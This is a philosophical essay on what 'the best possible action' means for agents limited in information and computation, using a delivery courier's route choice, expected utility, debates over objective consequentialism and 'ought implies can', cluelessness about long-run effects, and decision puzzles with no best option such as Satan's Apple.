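# What "the best possible action" means for agents with limits, including superintelligences

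## Options, scales of value and the meanings of "best"

In decision theory, ethics and the theory of artificial agents, the best possible action is one that no other action open to the agent would beat. An agent is anything that chooses, whether a person, a firm or a piece of software. Identifying the best action requires deciding what the alternatives were, what makes one result better than another, and whether to judge by what happened or by what the agent could have worked out beforehand. These decisions matter because real agents have limited information, time and computing power.

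Suppose a courier has 20 parcels to deliver from one depot, wants to be back as early as possible, and has a minute to choose the order of the stops. The "shortest" order is then the one that takes the least time. A minute is a tight limit because there are (n – 1)!/2 possible round trips through n points, according to Dry, Lee and colleagues in *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems*. For the depot plus 20 stops, that is about 1.2 billion billion.

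### Four orders the courier might call the best

"The best order" for a driver's deliveries can mean the one that would actually take the least time that day, given the traffic, the roadworks and the customers who are slow to the door. This is the objectively best action. It exists whether or not anyone can identify it, and on most days nobody finds out which order it was.

The courier has to choose using only the available evidence. Suppose two orders remain. One crosses a bridge and takes 100 minutes if the bridge is clear, or 160 if it is jammed. The other goes the long way round and always takes 120 minutes. If the chance of a jam is one in four, the bridge order has an expected time of 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 160 = 115 minutes, five fewer than the detour. It is therefore the expected-best action, even on a day when the bridge jams and the courier gets home 40 minutes later than the detour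 would have allowed.

Moral philosophers disagree about cases where this gap leads to harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* describes Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home. The teenager dies when the bus has a freak accident. Some utilitarians accept that Alice acted wrongly, because the results were terrible, but say she deserves no blame. Others judge whether an act is right by its likely or foreseeable consequences, and on that view she did nothing wrong.

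The courier usually can't identify the expected-best order, even though it depends only on evidence the courier already has. The map and the estimated travel times determine which order has the lowest expected time, but the courier cannot finish the arithmetic in a minute. The standard theory allows an agent to be ignorant of facts such as the traffic, but it requires the agent to know everything that follows logically from its own information. The statistician Leonard Savage raised this general problem in 1967, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* reprints. To comply fully with the theory, a person who has to bet on a remote digit of π would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

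Working out the best action is little help if the answer comes too late. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, use the term "calculative rationality" for a system that eventually returns what would have been the right choice when it started thinking. Their example is a chess program that picks the correct move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

So a third candidate is the best order the courier can find in the minute. Finding an order has to mean reaching it by thinking, because the courier could write down almost any order of the 20 addresses in a minute, including the shortest. We therefore have to compare ways of thinking that fit into the minute, each taken together with the order it leads to. Russell and Subramanian call an agent "metalevel rational" if, for every decision, it finds the best combination of computation and action in which the computation selects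 the action.

A minute is enough time to find a fairly short route. *A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Bradley Best, 2005) reports experiments in which people joined points on a screen into the shortest closed tour they could. With 20 randomly placed points, they took about 29 seconds on average, and their tours were 4.1% longer than the shortest. On another set of 20-point problems, designed by earlier researchers, they took about 40 seconds, and their tours were 8.2% longer. Joining points with straight lines is easier than planning a route through streets, so these figures make it plausible that a minute is enough, but they are a weaker guide to how well a working courier would do.

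The last candidate is the order produced by the best general method for problems of this kind. A method here is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every history of observations. The best policy over a year of deliveries may, on a given day, produce an order ten minutes longer than one the courier would have spotted at a glance. A terrible method can also produce the objectively best action, as when a courier sorts the addresses alphabetically and happens to get the shortest order. Russell and Subramanian think anyone building an agent should care most about the method, because designers control an agent's actions only through its program. They propose a standard called bounded optimality, which is met by the program that does best on a given machine.

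### Options, outcomes and expected utility

Decision theorists describe a choice in terms of acts, states and outcomes (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*). Acts are the options. States are the things outside the agent's control that affect the result, such as whether the bridge is clear or jammed. Outcomes are what the agent cares about for its own sake, here the time of getting back.

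The entry describes acts as "in some sense, things that she can do", and which acts count as options depends on that sense. It is debatable whether the courier "can" take the shortest order without any way of telling which it is. An action is also best only relative to a list of options, and people who draw up such lists leave things out. If the courier is free to hand three parcels to a colleague who is going that way, the shortest of the billion billion orders may no longer be the best thing to do.

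To compare options whose results are uncertain, the theory assigns each outcome o a number U(o), its utility, and averages these numbers using the probability of each outcome given the act:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum is over all possible outcomes. EU(A) is the expected utility of act A, and the rule is to choose an act with the highest expected utility. If several acts tie for the highest, any of them may be chosen.

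If the courier cares only about driving time and every minute counts the same, utility can be the driving time with a minus sign, and the bridge order is the better choice. But if one customer needs a parcel within 150 minutes, the courier might rate a return after 100 minutes at 10, after 120 at 8 and after 160 at 0. The bridge order then has an expected utility of 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5, and the detour has a higher expected utility of 8. Earlier is better on both scales, but the different spacing between the values reverses the choice.

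Real couriers care about more than minutes. In 2021 Amazon ran a competition to predict the stop sequences that its experienced drivers choose. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover more than 9,000 routes. The 6,112 routes that entrants could train their models on had an average of 148 stops. The organisers wanted sequences that a typical driver would consider convenient and safe as well as efficient. The shortest order on such a route might require the driver to cross a busy road on foot with a heavy box. Whether that order is the best one depends on a scale of value that somebody has to supply.

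When a scale of value doesn't measure a physical quantity such as time, its numbers usually come from preferences. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one gamble to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The agent must rank any two gambles consistently, no outcome can be infinitely better than another, and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not change their ranking. On this reading, utility summarizes what the agent would choose and need not be a further thing the agent pursues. Other philosophers, including John Broome, use the same mathematics to represent what is objectively better, regardless of what anyone prefers.

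### Why the zero carries no meaning

A utility function contains less information than its numbers appear to, because replacing every utility u with u′ = au + b, where a is positive and b is any number, changes no choice. The probabilities of an option's outcomes sum to 1, so its expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, and the option that ranked first still does.

Suppose three of the courier's options are certain to lead to outcomes worth 0, 10 and 12, and a fourth gives an even chance of 0 or 12. The table shows the expected utility of each option on that scale, on the same scale with 100 added to every value, and on a third scale that ranks the three outcomes in the same order but lowers the value of the middle one.

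| Option | u | u + 100 | Same ranking, different spacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 110 | 1 |
| C | 12 | 112 | 12 |
| Even chance of A or C | 6 | 106 | 6 |

B is better than the gamble on the first two scales and worse on the third. Adding 100 didn't change the comparison because it kept the relative sizes of the gaps the same. On both of the first two scales, the step from B to C is a fifth of the step from A to B. An agent's choices reveal those proportions. On either scale, the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives C with probability 5/6 and A otherwise. GreaterWrong's *Utility function* gives a similar example, where what matters about the numbers is that the interval from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% of the interval from no ice cream to vanilla.

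The zero point of a value scale is arbitrary. If the best option is worth 12 and B is worth 10, B appears to achieve 83% of the best available value. Adding 100 to both values raises that to 98%, while subtracting 11 instead makes B worth minus 1, yet the preferences are the same in every case. "Nearly as good as the best" and "worth nothing" therefore have no fixed meaning until someone names a baseline, or point of comparison.

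Length and duration do have a natural zero, so a tour that is 4.1% longer than the shortest is 4.1% longer whether measured in inches or centimetres. But the people in the experiments did not necessarily lose 4.1% of the value. A courier with a parcel due at noon might lose nothing by taking a route 4% longer, or might arrive late and lose the customer.

### A standard is not a procedure

"The best" can be a standard for judging actions without being a procedure for choosing them. This is the usual reply to the objection that nobody could do the calculations that maximising requires. Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, defended the view that an act is right when it produces the most good, arguing that objections from practical difficulty confuse an account of what makes acts right with a procedure for deciding what to do. Jeremy Bentham had already written that he did not expect anyone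 to work through his calculus of pleasures and pains before every moral judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws an analogy with a golfer, whose ball obeys the laws of physics even though the golfer calculates no forces before the shot.

The courier's standard might be the time of return, and the procedure might be to go round the outside of the district and pick up the inner stops on the way. The standard can even count against using itself as a procedure, because a courier who tried to calculate the expected time of every possible order of stops would still be at the depot at nightfall.

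Some philosophers would see no incoherence in judging acts by a standard that nobody consults when deciding, but others are uneasy. One objection is that such a standard no longer guides conduct. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, warns that it can be problematic to tell people to decide by rules and then deny the rules any part in what makes their acts right. The first objection has a fair answer, since people can still use the standard to compare procedures and to revise them as they learn more. Hooker's worry is harder to answer in ethics, where someone who faithfully follows the recommended rule may still be told that the act was wrong. It matters less for the courier, because a sound method sometimes gives a slow route and nobody need feel accused when it does.

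### Better than every human, and best possible

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. The mathematician I. J. Good similarly defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Both definitions are relative to human performance, so a system could meet either one without always choosing the best possible action.

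Yudkowsky's *Superintelligent* treats "optimal" and "strongly superhuman" as separate grades of performance. Either can occur without the other. In tic-tac-toe, his example, a superintelligence plays perfectly but still cannot beat a careful human, who can play perfectly too. The reverse may hold in the courier's case, where a machine could find a quicker order than any human dispatcher could and still miss the quickest one.

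The fuller text of the LessWrong entry claims more than that a superintelligence outperforms humans, but it still measures the machine against what humans can find. If a person can see a policy that would serve the machine's goals better than the one someone predicts it will follow, the prediction is probably wrong, because the machine would have seen the better policy too. This doesn't rule out better policies that neither the person nor the machine has thought of. The text also accepts that superintelligences would be bounded, with finite speed and knowledge. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, goes a little further and allows that an agent could be superintelligent without being fully rational about means and ends in every domain.

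Whether such a machine, or the courier, could do what is best depends first on whether "could" covers an order that the agent has no way of identifying. Some choices have no best option, and where there is one, the agent may be unable to compute it or learn it. Thinking also takes time, which raises the questions of when to stop, which program would do best on a given machine, and what happens when the agent has to reason about itself. The remaining practical questions are how to measure a shortfall from the best, when an action is not worth doing, whether anyone should build a machine that aims at the maximum, and what use the standard of the best still has.

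## Whether an agent can do what would in fact be best

The courier could find the quickest order of stops by luck, but it would be odd to blame a courier for missing that order when they can't tell which one it is. Philosophers have argued about what "can" means in such cases mainly when discussing objective consequentialism, the moral theory that an agent ought always to do whatever will in fact have the best consequences. If nobody can do that, the theory seems to require the impossible.

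### Losing to Karpov

Howard-Snyder (1997), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, uses a game of chess to argue that someone can be unable to do what would be best even if she is able to take each step. Suppose someone's career depends on beating Anatoly Karpov, the former world champion, and she tries and loses. She was able to make any legal move at every turn, and at least one series of moves would have beaten him, yet it seems plainly false that she could have beaten Karpov. Howard-Snyder thinks the same is true of producing the best consequences, because the right series of choices in ordinary life is even harder to find than a winning line against a champion.

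Andrić (2016), in *Is Objective Consequentialism Compatible with the Principle that “Ought” Implies “Can”?*, sets the argument out in steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. If objective consequentialism is true, you ought to produce the best consequences whatever situation you are in.
2. There are situations in which you can't produce them.
3. "Ought" implies "can": nobody has a moral obligation to do what they cannot do.
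4. So there are situations in which you have no obligation to produce the best consequences.
5. So objective consequentialism is false.

Premise 2 is the surprising one because it relies on the idea that ignorance can make a person unable to do something. Andrić explains this with a chain of actions, each of which the novice would perform by performing the one before. She would play the winning series of moves by moving her hand, beat Karpov by playing those moves, and bring about the best consequences by beating him. She can move her hand and play the moves, but she can't beat Karpov because she doesn't know that this series wins. She therefore can't bring about the best consequences.

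Howard-Snyder supports the verdict by arguing that, in the sense that matters for obligation, an agent can do something only if choosing to do it would make it very likely that she does it. Her reason is that saying someone ought to do a thing makes that person responsible for it, and people are responsible only for what is up to them. She requires success to be very likely rather than certain because the tennis player Pete Sampras can serve an ace against most opponents even though he sometimes fails.

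On this view, a lucky win doesn't demonstrate ability. Howard-Snyder draws on the logician Mark Brown, who argued that it is invalid to infer "she can do it" from "she did it", or "she can do A, or she can do B" from "she can do A or B". Someone facing a shuffled pack can draw a card that is either red or black, but can't draw a red one at will, even if the top card happens to be red. The philosopher J. L. Austin disagreed, holding that a golfer who sinks a difficult putt has thereby shown the ability to sink it. Howard-Snyder replies dryly to anyone who sides with Austin that hitting on the best consequences by chance is about as unlikely as her beating Karpov, so she is willing to accept that objective consequentialism has about a one-in-a-billion chance of being true.

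Her condition might excuse people from too many duties. People sometimes don't know the correct moral theory, and if that ignorance makes them unable to do what they ought, it would seem to cancel their duty to do it. She replies that such ignorance is rare and often the person's own fault, and that earnestly trying to do right raises the chance of doing it. But this reply requires only that trying significantly increase the likelihood of success, which is a looser standard than "very likely". The looser standard helps her opponents a little, because a novice who tries to beat Karpov probably has a better chance than one who moves at random.

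### Opening a safe without the combination

In his reply, *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism* (1999), Erik Carlson doubts that people typically cannot produce the best consequences, because there is a weaker sense of "can". In this sense, a person can perform an action if there is some description of it under which they would succeed by trying. Suppose a safe opens when you dial 448-961-5237. Trying to "open the safe" would fail, but you can dial any ten-digit number, so trying to "dial 448-961-5237" would succeed and open the safe. This assumes that dialling the number and opening the safe are one action under two descriptions. In Carlson's variant for philosophers who count them as two actions, you can open the safe if there is something else you would succeed in doing if you tried, and by doing it you would open the safe.

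The weaker sense of "can" implies that people are able to do implausibly many things. Wiland (2005), in *Monkeys, Typewriters, and Objective Consequentialism*, argues that whatever you do, you could almost certainly do something else with even better consequences, so if objective consequentialism is true, almost every action is wrong. One of his examples, which Andrić takes up, is an article explaining how to cure AIDS. You can press the keys in the right order, so on Carlson's account you can write the article. But if you could write it, ordinary morality would surely require you to, and it doesn't. Andrić concludes that Howard-Snyder is right about "can". Elinor Mason likewise takes the Karpov example to show that mere possibility is too weak a limit on what a moral theory may require people to do.

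Mozaffar Qizilbash (1999) goes further than Howard-Snyder in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*. He separates being intellectually able to make each of the winning moves from the kind of ability that obligation requires. He thinks "very likely" understates the second, because if it is up to me whether I do something, there must be a sense in which my choosing to do it ensures that I will.

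Howard-Snyder's *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999) defends her original argument. According to Andrić, she grants that the novice could have beaten Karpov in one sense, but denies that this is the sense in "ought implies can", and appeals to how people use that principle. Henne, Chituc and colleagues (2016) say that recent experiments suggest ordinary people don't judge in line with "ought implies can", which would weaken her appeal. They describe an experiment about a man who has promised to meet a friend for lunch at noon and can't get there, in one version because he chose not to leave in time. That version counts little against her, however, because she already holds that an inability doesn't excuse someone who brought it on through his own failures.

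### A duty to do the best, or a duty to play the right move

In another reply, Carlson grants Howard-Snyder's sense of "can" but distinguishes two readings of "You ought to produce the best consequences". It might mean that you ought to perform a particular action, such as dialling 448-961-5237, which would in fact produce the best consequences. Or it might mean that you ought to perform an action of the type "producing the best consequences". Carlson says that objective consequentialists need accept only the first claim, which concerns an action you can perform.

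Howard-Snyder presses them on what the duty then is. If the duty is still to do whatever has the best consequences, the novice can't comply, for the same reason that she can't beat Karpov. If the duty is just to play a certain series of moves, the theory becomes an enormous list of instructions with nothing in common. One person might be obliged to play e2–e4, another to check her email and a third to take two steps to the left.

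Andrić defends the list. Each act is on it because its consequences are better than those of the alternatives, and the purpose of the general theory is to state this condition. The condition explains what makes an act obligatory without adding a further obligation to "do whatever meets the condition". So the novice ought to play the winning moves, and she can play them, but she has no duty under the description "beat Karpov". She may fairly complain that she didn't know which moves she ought to play, but Andrić treats this as a separate complaint, because the original argument tried to show that she can't do something from the fact that she doesn't know how to do it.

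I think this keeps the theory consistent but makes it less useful. An obligation that nobody is in a position to recognise can strictly satisfy "ought implies can" and still seem unfair. Andrić later develops four arguments of this sort against objective consequentialism, based on the considerations that make the principle attractive. Qizilbash had already reached a similar position by different arguments. He thinks the theory's chief defence is to restrict it to actions that people can perform, and that Howard-Snyder doesn't take this defence seriously enough. But he also thinks that arguments connected with "ought implies can" discredit even the restricted theory. He worries, among other things, that a theory insensitive to human weakness is an implausible test of right and wrong for human beings. He thinks his arguments also cause trouble for subjective consequentialism, which judges acts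 by the agent's beliefs or evidence, so moving from actual to expected consequences would not be enough to avoid them.

Part of the dispute disappears if "ought" has more than one use. A chess coach going over a lost game may tell a student "you ought to have moved the knight", knowing that the student could never have seen why. The coach is describing the ideal move without blaming the student. But "you ought to make the winning move" is useless as advice during a game, because the player still has to work out which move that is. Even if Howard-Snyder is right about obligation, there is no problem with using "the best possible action" as the coach uses "ought", to describe the ideal.

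### What more intelligence changes

A superintelligence connected to the internet could send any email. Perhaps one of these emails would read as gibberish to everybody but set off a chain of accidents that led to a better outcome than any of the machine's other options would. There are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, using only 26 letters and a space. The machine can send any of them, so it can bring about that outcome in Carlson's sense, but not in Howard-Snyder's unless it has some way of finding the message.

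Greater intelligence removes some inabilities of this kind. Chess programs now beat the best human players, so a program that sets out to beat Karpov will very probably win, and it meets Howard-Snyder's condition. It can win without finding the best move in every position, which may take far too much computation. The novice lost because she couldn't work out enough of what followed from rules she already knew. Curing a disease may be partly like this, if the necessary evidence is scattered through journals and nobody has put it together. A machine that could put it together would be able to write the article that you and I can't, and not writing it might then be a real failure. An agent that becomes more capable can do more, so "best available" can also become a higher standard for it.

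By contrast, a superintelligence with one attempt at the safe and no clues has the same one-in-ten-billion chance of opening it as a child does. It would presumably look for worn buttons or study the owner's habits, but then it would be gathering evidence as well as reasoning better.

Finding the ideal email is more like opening the safe than like playing chess, but the evidence is much harder to get. An email's effects depend on who reads it, what they do next, whom they delay in a corridor, and everything that follows. Suppose the error in a forecast of these effects doubles every day. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times more precisely would then extend the forecast by only about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. Another 1,000-fold improvement would add about ten more days. A superintelligence could forecast further ahead than we can and still have no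 idea what the email would lead to in a century.

An agent that knows which action would be best might still be unable to do it on purpose. Hájek (2024), in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, imagines that entering a pub at one exact millisecond would lead to a history full of Buddhas and Einsteins, while entering a millisecond later would lead to one full of Hitlers and Stalins. Even if God tells you which is which, you can't time your arrival to the millisecond, so you can't choose to arrive at the good moment. Hájek calls this problem clumsiness. A machine sending an email would be much less clumsy, since it can fix every character and may be able to control the timing very finely, so it could do on purpose more of what a person could do only by luck.

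Hájek also doubts that there are any facts for the prophecy to describe. Suppose you stayed at home, but if you had gone to the pub, someone would have tossed a coin. Hájek thinks it is not true that the first coin tossed would have landed heads, and not true that it would have landed tails. The same holds for which sperm would have reached which egg, and for the lives of all the descendants. If he is right, an unsent email has no complete set of consequences, and there is often no objectively best action for even the cleverest agent to find.

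Other philosophers hold that there is always a full truth about what would have happened, though nobody can know it. Hilary Greaves, whom Hájek quotes, claims only that there is such a truth if the world is deterministic and the act is described precisely enough. Hájek answers that even a perfect description of one person's visit to a pub covers a minuscule part of the world, and the rest also affects how history would have gone. He adds that we can't cleanly hold the rest fixed as it actually was, because in a deterministic world a different act requires either a break in the laws of nature or a different past. His doubts are much stronger for distant effects than for near ones. We can usually say whether the courier would have met a traffic jam on the bridge without settling the history of the next thousand years.

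### Better, when the long run is unknown

If we are this ignorant of distant effects, we might be unable to tell which of two actions is better, let alone which action is best. James Lenman argued in 2000 that this is a serious problem for consequentialism, because even trivial acts can change who gets conceived, and those people's acts change who gets conceived after them. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare present his argument in an extreme form. On this version, if consequentialism is true, it is almost impossible to tell whether Hitler acted wrongly, because starting the Holocaust altered the identities of a great many later people. But it is not at all hard to tell, so consequentialism is false.

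Suppose that saving a child does one unit of visible good, and that the unknown long-run effects of saving the child, compared with not doing so, are equally likely to be worth plus 1,000 or minus 1,000. The total difference is then either plus 1,001 or minus 999. Saving the child turns out better only half the time, but its expected value is one unit higher. Ignorance of the long run therefore makes it harder to judge which action will in fact be better, but does not change judgements about expected value.

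The first of these problems is worse for "best" than for "better". Suppose an agent has 100 options whose long-run effects are independent, have the same probability distribution, and far outweigh any effects the agent can foresee. The option that looks best will beat any particular rival about half the time, but it will beat all 99 only about one time in 100. With as many options as there are possible emails, the agent's chance of picking the one that is in fact best is practically zero.

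Defenders of consequentialism have mostly relied on expected value. Lenman objects that this requires a controversial principle for dividing up the unknown possibilities and giving them equal probabilities. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, also titled *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, says the principle is unnecessary because nobody has offered a reason against saving a child. *The Cluelessness Objection* adds that if we have no idea what the invisible consequences are, they give us no reason for or against any option, so the visible reasons decide the matter. The child might turn out to be the ancestor of a future Hitler, but might equally turn out to be the ancestor of someone who stops one.

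I find this convincing where the unknowns are symmetrical, but often they aren't. A programme that reduces child mortality might raise or lower the size of later generations, and larger generations might do more good or more harm. There is some evidence on each side and no obvious reason for it to cancel. If any estimate of the long-run difference between minus 5 and plus 5 is consistent with the evidence, a visible benefit of 1 gives a total between minus 4 and plus 6. Neither option is then clearly better in expectation, even if the agent has only two to choose from.

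Someone could accept all this and remain an objective consequentialist. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that cluelessness should trouble consequentialists no more than scepticism about knowledge troubles people who believe in a world independent of our minds. One point in his favour is that an unknown fact about which action is better would still be a fact. This seems a fair answer to Lenman, though not to Hájek, who doubts that the fact exists. It also doesn't help anyone choose. Hájek's example of a psychopath who connects a doomsday device to a fair coin suggests that the choice has to depend on probabilities anyway. Beforehand, it is true only that there is a one-in-two chance that billions of people would die, and that chance is enough to condemn the act.

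An agent can also assign probabilities only to outcomes it has thought of. A mill owner in 1800 choosing between coal and water power could not have assigned a probability to global warming, because it had not occurred to him. He could have set aside a small probability for "something I haven't thought of", but he would not have known what value to give it. Suppose the foreseen outcomes of two options average 10 and 8, and each option also has a 5% chance of leading to something unforeseen. The foreseen outcomes give the first option a lead of 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. It keeps that lead unless the second option's unforeseen outcomes are better than the first's by more than 38 on average, since 0.05 × 38 = 1.9. Whether 38 is a large difference depends on the stakes, and an agent that hasn't thought of the outcomes is badly placed to judge.

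Options can go unnoticed too, and Carlson mentions in passing that identifying the alternatives is a problem in its own right. An option nobody has thought of can easily change whether coal is best, though not whether it is better than water. An unforeseen outcome can change either judgement. A superintelligence would think of many more options and outcomes than we do, but it would also have more powerful actions to assess, and their effects might depend on science it hadn't yet discovered. So I wouldn't assume it would foresee everything.

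### Counting on one's own later failures

Sometimes an agent can foresee the obstacle, because it is the agent's own later behaviour. In 1986 Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter described Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best thing he could do is accept and write the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it. If he declines, the editor will find someone who will write a decent review, though not as good as the one he could have written.

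Suppose a review by the professor is worth 10, a review by the other person 6, and no review 0. Actualists say he ought to decline, because he would in fact fail to write the review if he accepted, so accepting leads to 0 and declining to 6. Possibilists consider everything he could do over time. They say he ought to accept, because the best course open to him is to accept and then write the review, and nothing would prevent him from writing it. The two sides agree on the facts and the values but disagree about which available action is best.

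The objection to actualism is that it excuses the professor because he is lazy. A conscientious colleague would have to accept, while he may decline. Jackson and Pargetter soften this by saying that he ought to accept and write, even though he ought not to accept. The two claims are compatible because accepting and writing is worth 10, while accepting by itself leads to 0. Possibilism doesn't excuse him, but if he follows its advice only halfway, as everybody expects him to, the editor gets no review.

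If the failure is uncertain, expected value is a compromise. Let p be the probability that the professor writes the review once he has accepted. Accepting has an expected value of 10p, which is greater than 6 only if p is above 0.6. This approach is close to actualism, since it treats his later conduct as something to predict. A possibilist will object that he shouldn't assign odds to his own choices as if they were outside his control.

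The answer depends partly on what the professor can decide now. *Actualism and Complex Actions* (2009), a philosophy blog post, distinguishes complex actions from mere sequences of acts. Driving to the store is a complex action because a person can do it in a single exercise of agency, even though it involves many small movements. The post responds to Doug Portmore's suggestion that practical reasoning can end in an intention to carry out a whole sequence of acts spread over time. Accepting a review in March and writing it in June looks more like a mere sequence. Howard-Snyder's condition on ability supports the same conclusion, because choosing in March to write the review doesn't make it likely that the professor will write it. But if he could choose in March to clear his diary and give a colleague permission to nag him, and if that would work, then he could settle now on both accepting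 and writing, and an actualist would have no reason to rule that out.

This also explains why the dispute concerns only an agent's own future. Portmore's *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems* describes cases where an act does good only if someone performs another act later. When the later act is someone else's and that person certainly won't perform it, hardly anyone recommends the earlier one. For a machine, it may be unclear whether the later act would be its own. If its operators will retrain it before June, the system that should finish the job may have different goals from the one that agreed to it.

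Advisers face this question too. In her reply to Carlson and Qizilbash, Howard-Snyder doubts that obeying God would ensure the best consequences. Even a God who cared only about consequences would presumably allow for human disobedience and error when issuing commands, and wouldn't simply command whatever would be best if people did it. A superintelligence advising the professor would have the same reason to tell him to decline. If he asked what the best thing he could possibly do was, it could also truthfully answer that he should accept the review and write it.

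## Choices that have no best option

The professor had a handful of options, and even the courier has a finite number of possible orders. When an agent can rank a finite list consistently, at least one option must be best. The agent can find one by going down the list and always keeping the better of two options. Nothing will beat the one left at the end, though others may tie with it. This method fails if the list never ends or if the agent can't rank some of the options against each other, and greater intelligence doesn't necessarily help with either problem.

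### Options that improve without end

Suppose you may name any positive whole number n and will receive n units of value. Naming a million gets you a million units, but a million and one would have been better, and every number you could name has a better one above it. Now suppose the prize is 1 – 1/n. There is still no best number, but this game has a supremum, a least upper bound on the values of the options, which is 1. No number earns you exactly 1, but naming 1,000 gets you within 0.001 of it and naming a billion gets you within a billionth. The first game has no upper bound, so whatever number you name, another would have earned you a trillion units more.

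Both games rank the numbers in the same order and differ only in how far apart the values are, so an agent's utility function determines which game it is playing. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine that God lets you choose any finite lifespan. If the value of a longer life rises towards a bound, they suggest the vague guideline of picking a large number, which gets you very close to the bound. If every extra year is worth as much as the last, they think there isn't even a vague guideline unless someone stipulates an arbitrary threshold. We can only rank the choices, for example by saying that asking for two years is more rational than asking for one.

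Ranking the answers seems better than declaring a dilemma in which all of them are wrong. Someone who asks for three years and someone who asks for a trillion could both have done better, but the first has made a much worse choice. But the ranking doesn't settle where to stop, and a program that looked for the best number before answering would never answer. Arntzenius and colleagues compare this to Buridan's ass, which stands between two equally attractive bales of hay and will presumably eat one rather than starve. The comparison is imperfect because the ass loses nothing by picking either bale, while anyone who names a number passes up a better one.

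In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which improves forever, and asked when we should drink it (reprinted in Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem*, 2013). Waiting another year is always better than drinking the wine now, but an owner who always waits never drinks it.

A risk of death can give the owner a best time to drink the wine. Suppose the wine's value equals its age in years and the owner has a 10% chance of dying each year. The expected value of planning to drink it after t years is t × 0.9ᵗ, which peaks at about 3.5 when t is nine or ten. But if the wine's value doubles every year, the expected value is 2ᵗ × 0.9ᵗ = 1.8ᵗ, which grows without limit. Every plan is then worse than planning to wait longer, even though an owner who plans to wait long enough will almost certainly die before drinking the wine. If the owner had a fixed last day of life,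 both cases would have a best plan, because there would be only finitely many years to choose from.

An agent with finite resources can still have infinitely many options. *God Meets Satan's Apple* (Rubio 2017) describes a blank cheque on an account that holds $77. The bank handles any real-numbered amount, but it voids a cheque that would empty the account. For any amount below $77, there is a larger one that is also below $77, so no amount is best. At an ordinary bank, which deals in whole cents, the best cheque would be for $76.99. A computer with a deadline and a fixed number of output bits likewise has only finitely many possible outputs, so at least one of them is best if its utility function ranks them all.

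Ordinary plans may lack a maximum for a different reason. Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that plans of limited scope can almost always be improved by extending them, so there is hardly ever an optimal one. In his example, an office robot has to deliver a document to either of two offices, and going to office 1 has the higher expected value. Going to office 2 and then recharging the battery is better than just going to office 1, because the recharge is useful in itself. Going to office 1 and then recharging is better still, and the robot could add another errand to that. A plan for the robot's whole existence couldn't be extended, but it would be too large to construct. Even an agent that noticed only 300 yes-or-no features of its surroundings would have about 10⁹⁰ situations to plan for.

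Pollock's alternative is for the agent to merge everything it currently intends to do into a master plan, and to prefer whichever version of that plan has the higher expected value. In *Plans And Decisions* (2005), he describes the result as a process that never terminates and has no precise target. Some of the difficulty comes from comparing plans of different lengths. If the robot compares everything it could do by five o'clock, it can recharge after either delivery, and office 1 is the better choice. But somebody has to choose the cut-off, and a robot that only planned until five might have a flat battery at six.

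### Satan's Apple

In a puzzle that Arntzenius and colleagues call Satan's Apple, an agent improves its position with every choice but ends in disaster. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any she likes. She suffers no penalty unless she takes infinitely many, in which case she has to leave the Garden of Eden but may eat the pieces she took. Her first priority is to stay, and her second is to eat as much apple as possible.

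Satan asks Eve to think only about piece 1. If she takes finitely many of the other pieces, piece 1 gives her more apple without any penalty. If she takes infinitely many of them, she will have to leave the Garden anyway, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. So she does better to take it, whatever else she takes. The same reasoning applies to every other piece, so she takes them all and loses the Garden.

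In the simplified version that Rubio uses, Eve has to leave only if she eats the whole apple. This penalty leaves a gap in Satan's argument, because if she had taken all the other pieces, she would do better to refuse the remaining one.

Suppose piece 1 is half the apple, piece 2 a quarter, piece 3 an eighth, and so on. If Eve takes the first ten pieces, she gets 1,023/1,024 of the apple and stays in the Garden. If she also takes the eleventh, she gets 2,047/2,048 and still stays. Each further piece brings the value of her choice closer to that of having both the whole apple and the Garden, but if she takes the whole apple, she ends up far worse off than if she had taken none.

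Satan's argument is invalid if Eve has to choose all her pieces at once. A similar argument is valid when there is a best option. Suppose you have finitely many outfits, and your green trousers go better than any other pair with whatever else you might wear. Your best outfit must then include the green trousers, because swapping them in would improve any outfit without them. Eve has no best set of pieces, so Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she needn't take a piece just because taking it is better whatever else she does. She can take some very large finite number and stop.

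Now suppose she decides about one piece at a time, faster and faster, so that she finishes within an hour. If she can irrevocably bind herself to taking only the first million pieces, she is in much the same position as before, with many good plans and no best one. Merely resolving to stop at a million won't work, because once she has a million pieces she can still change her mind, and she will see that one more would do her no harm.

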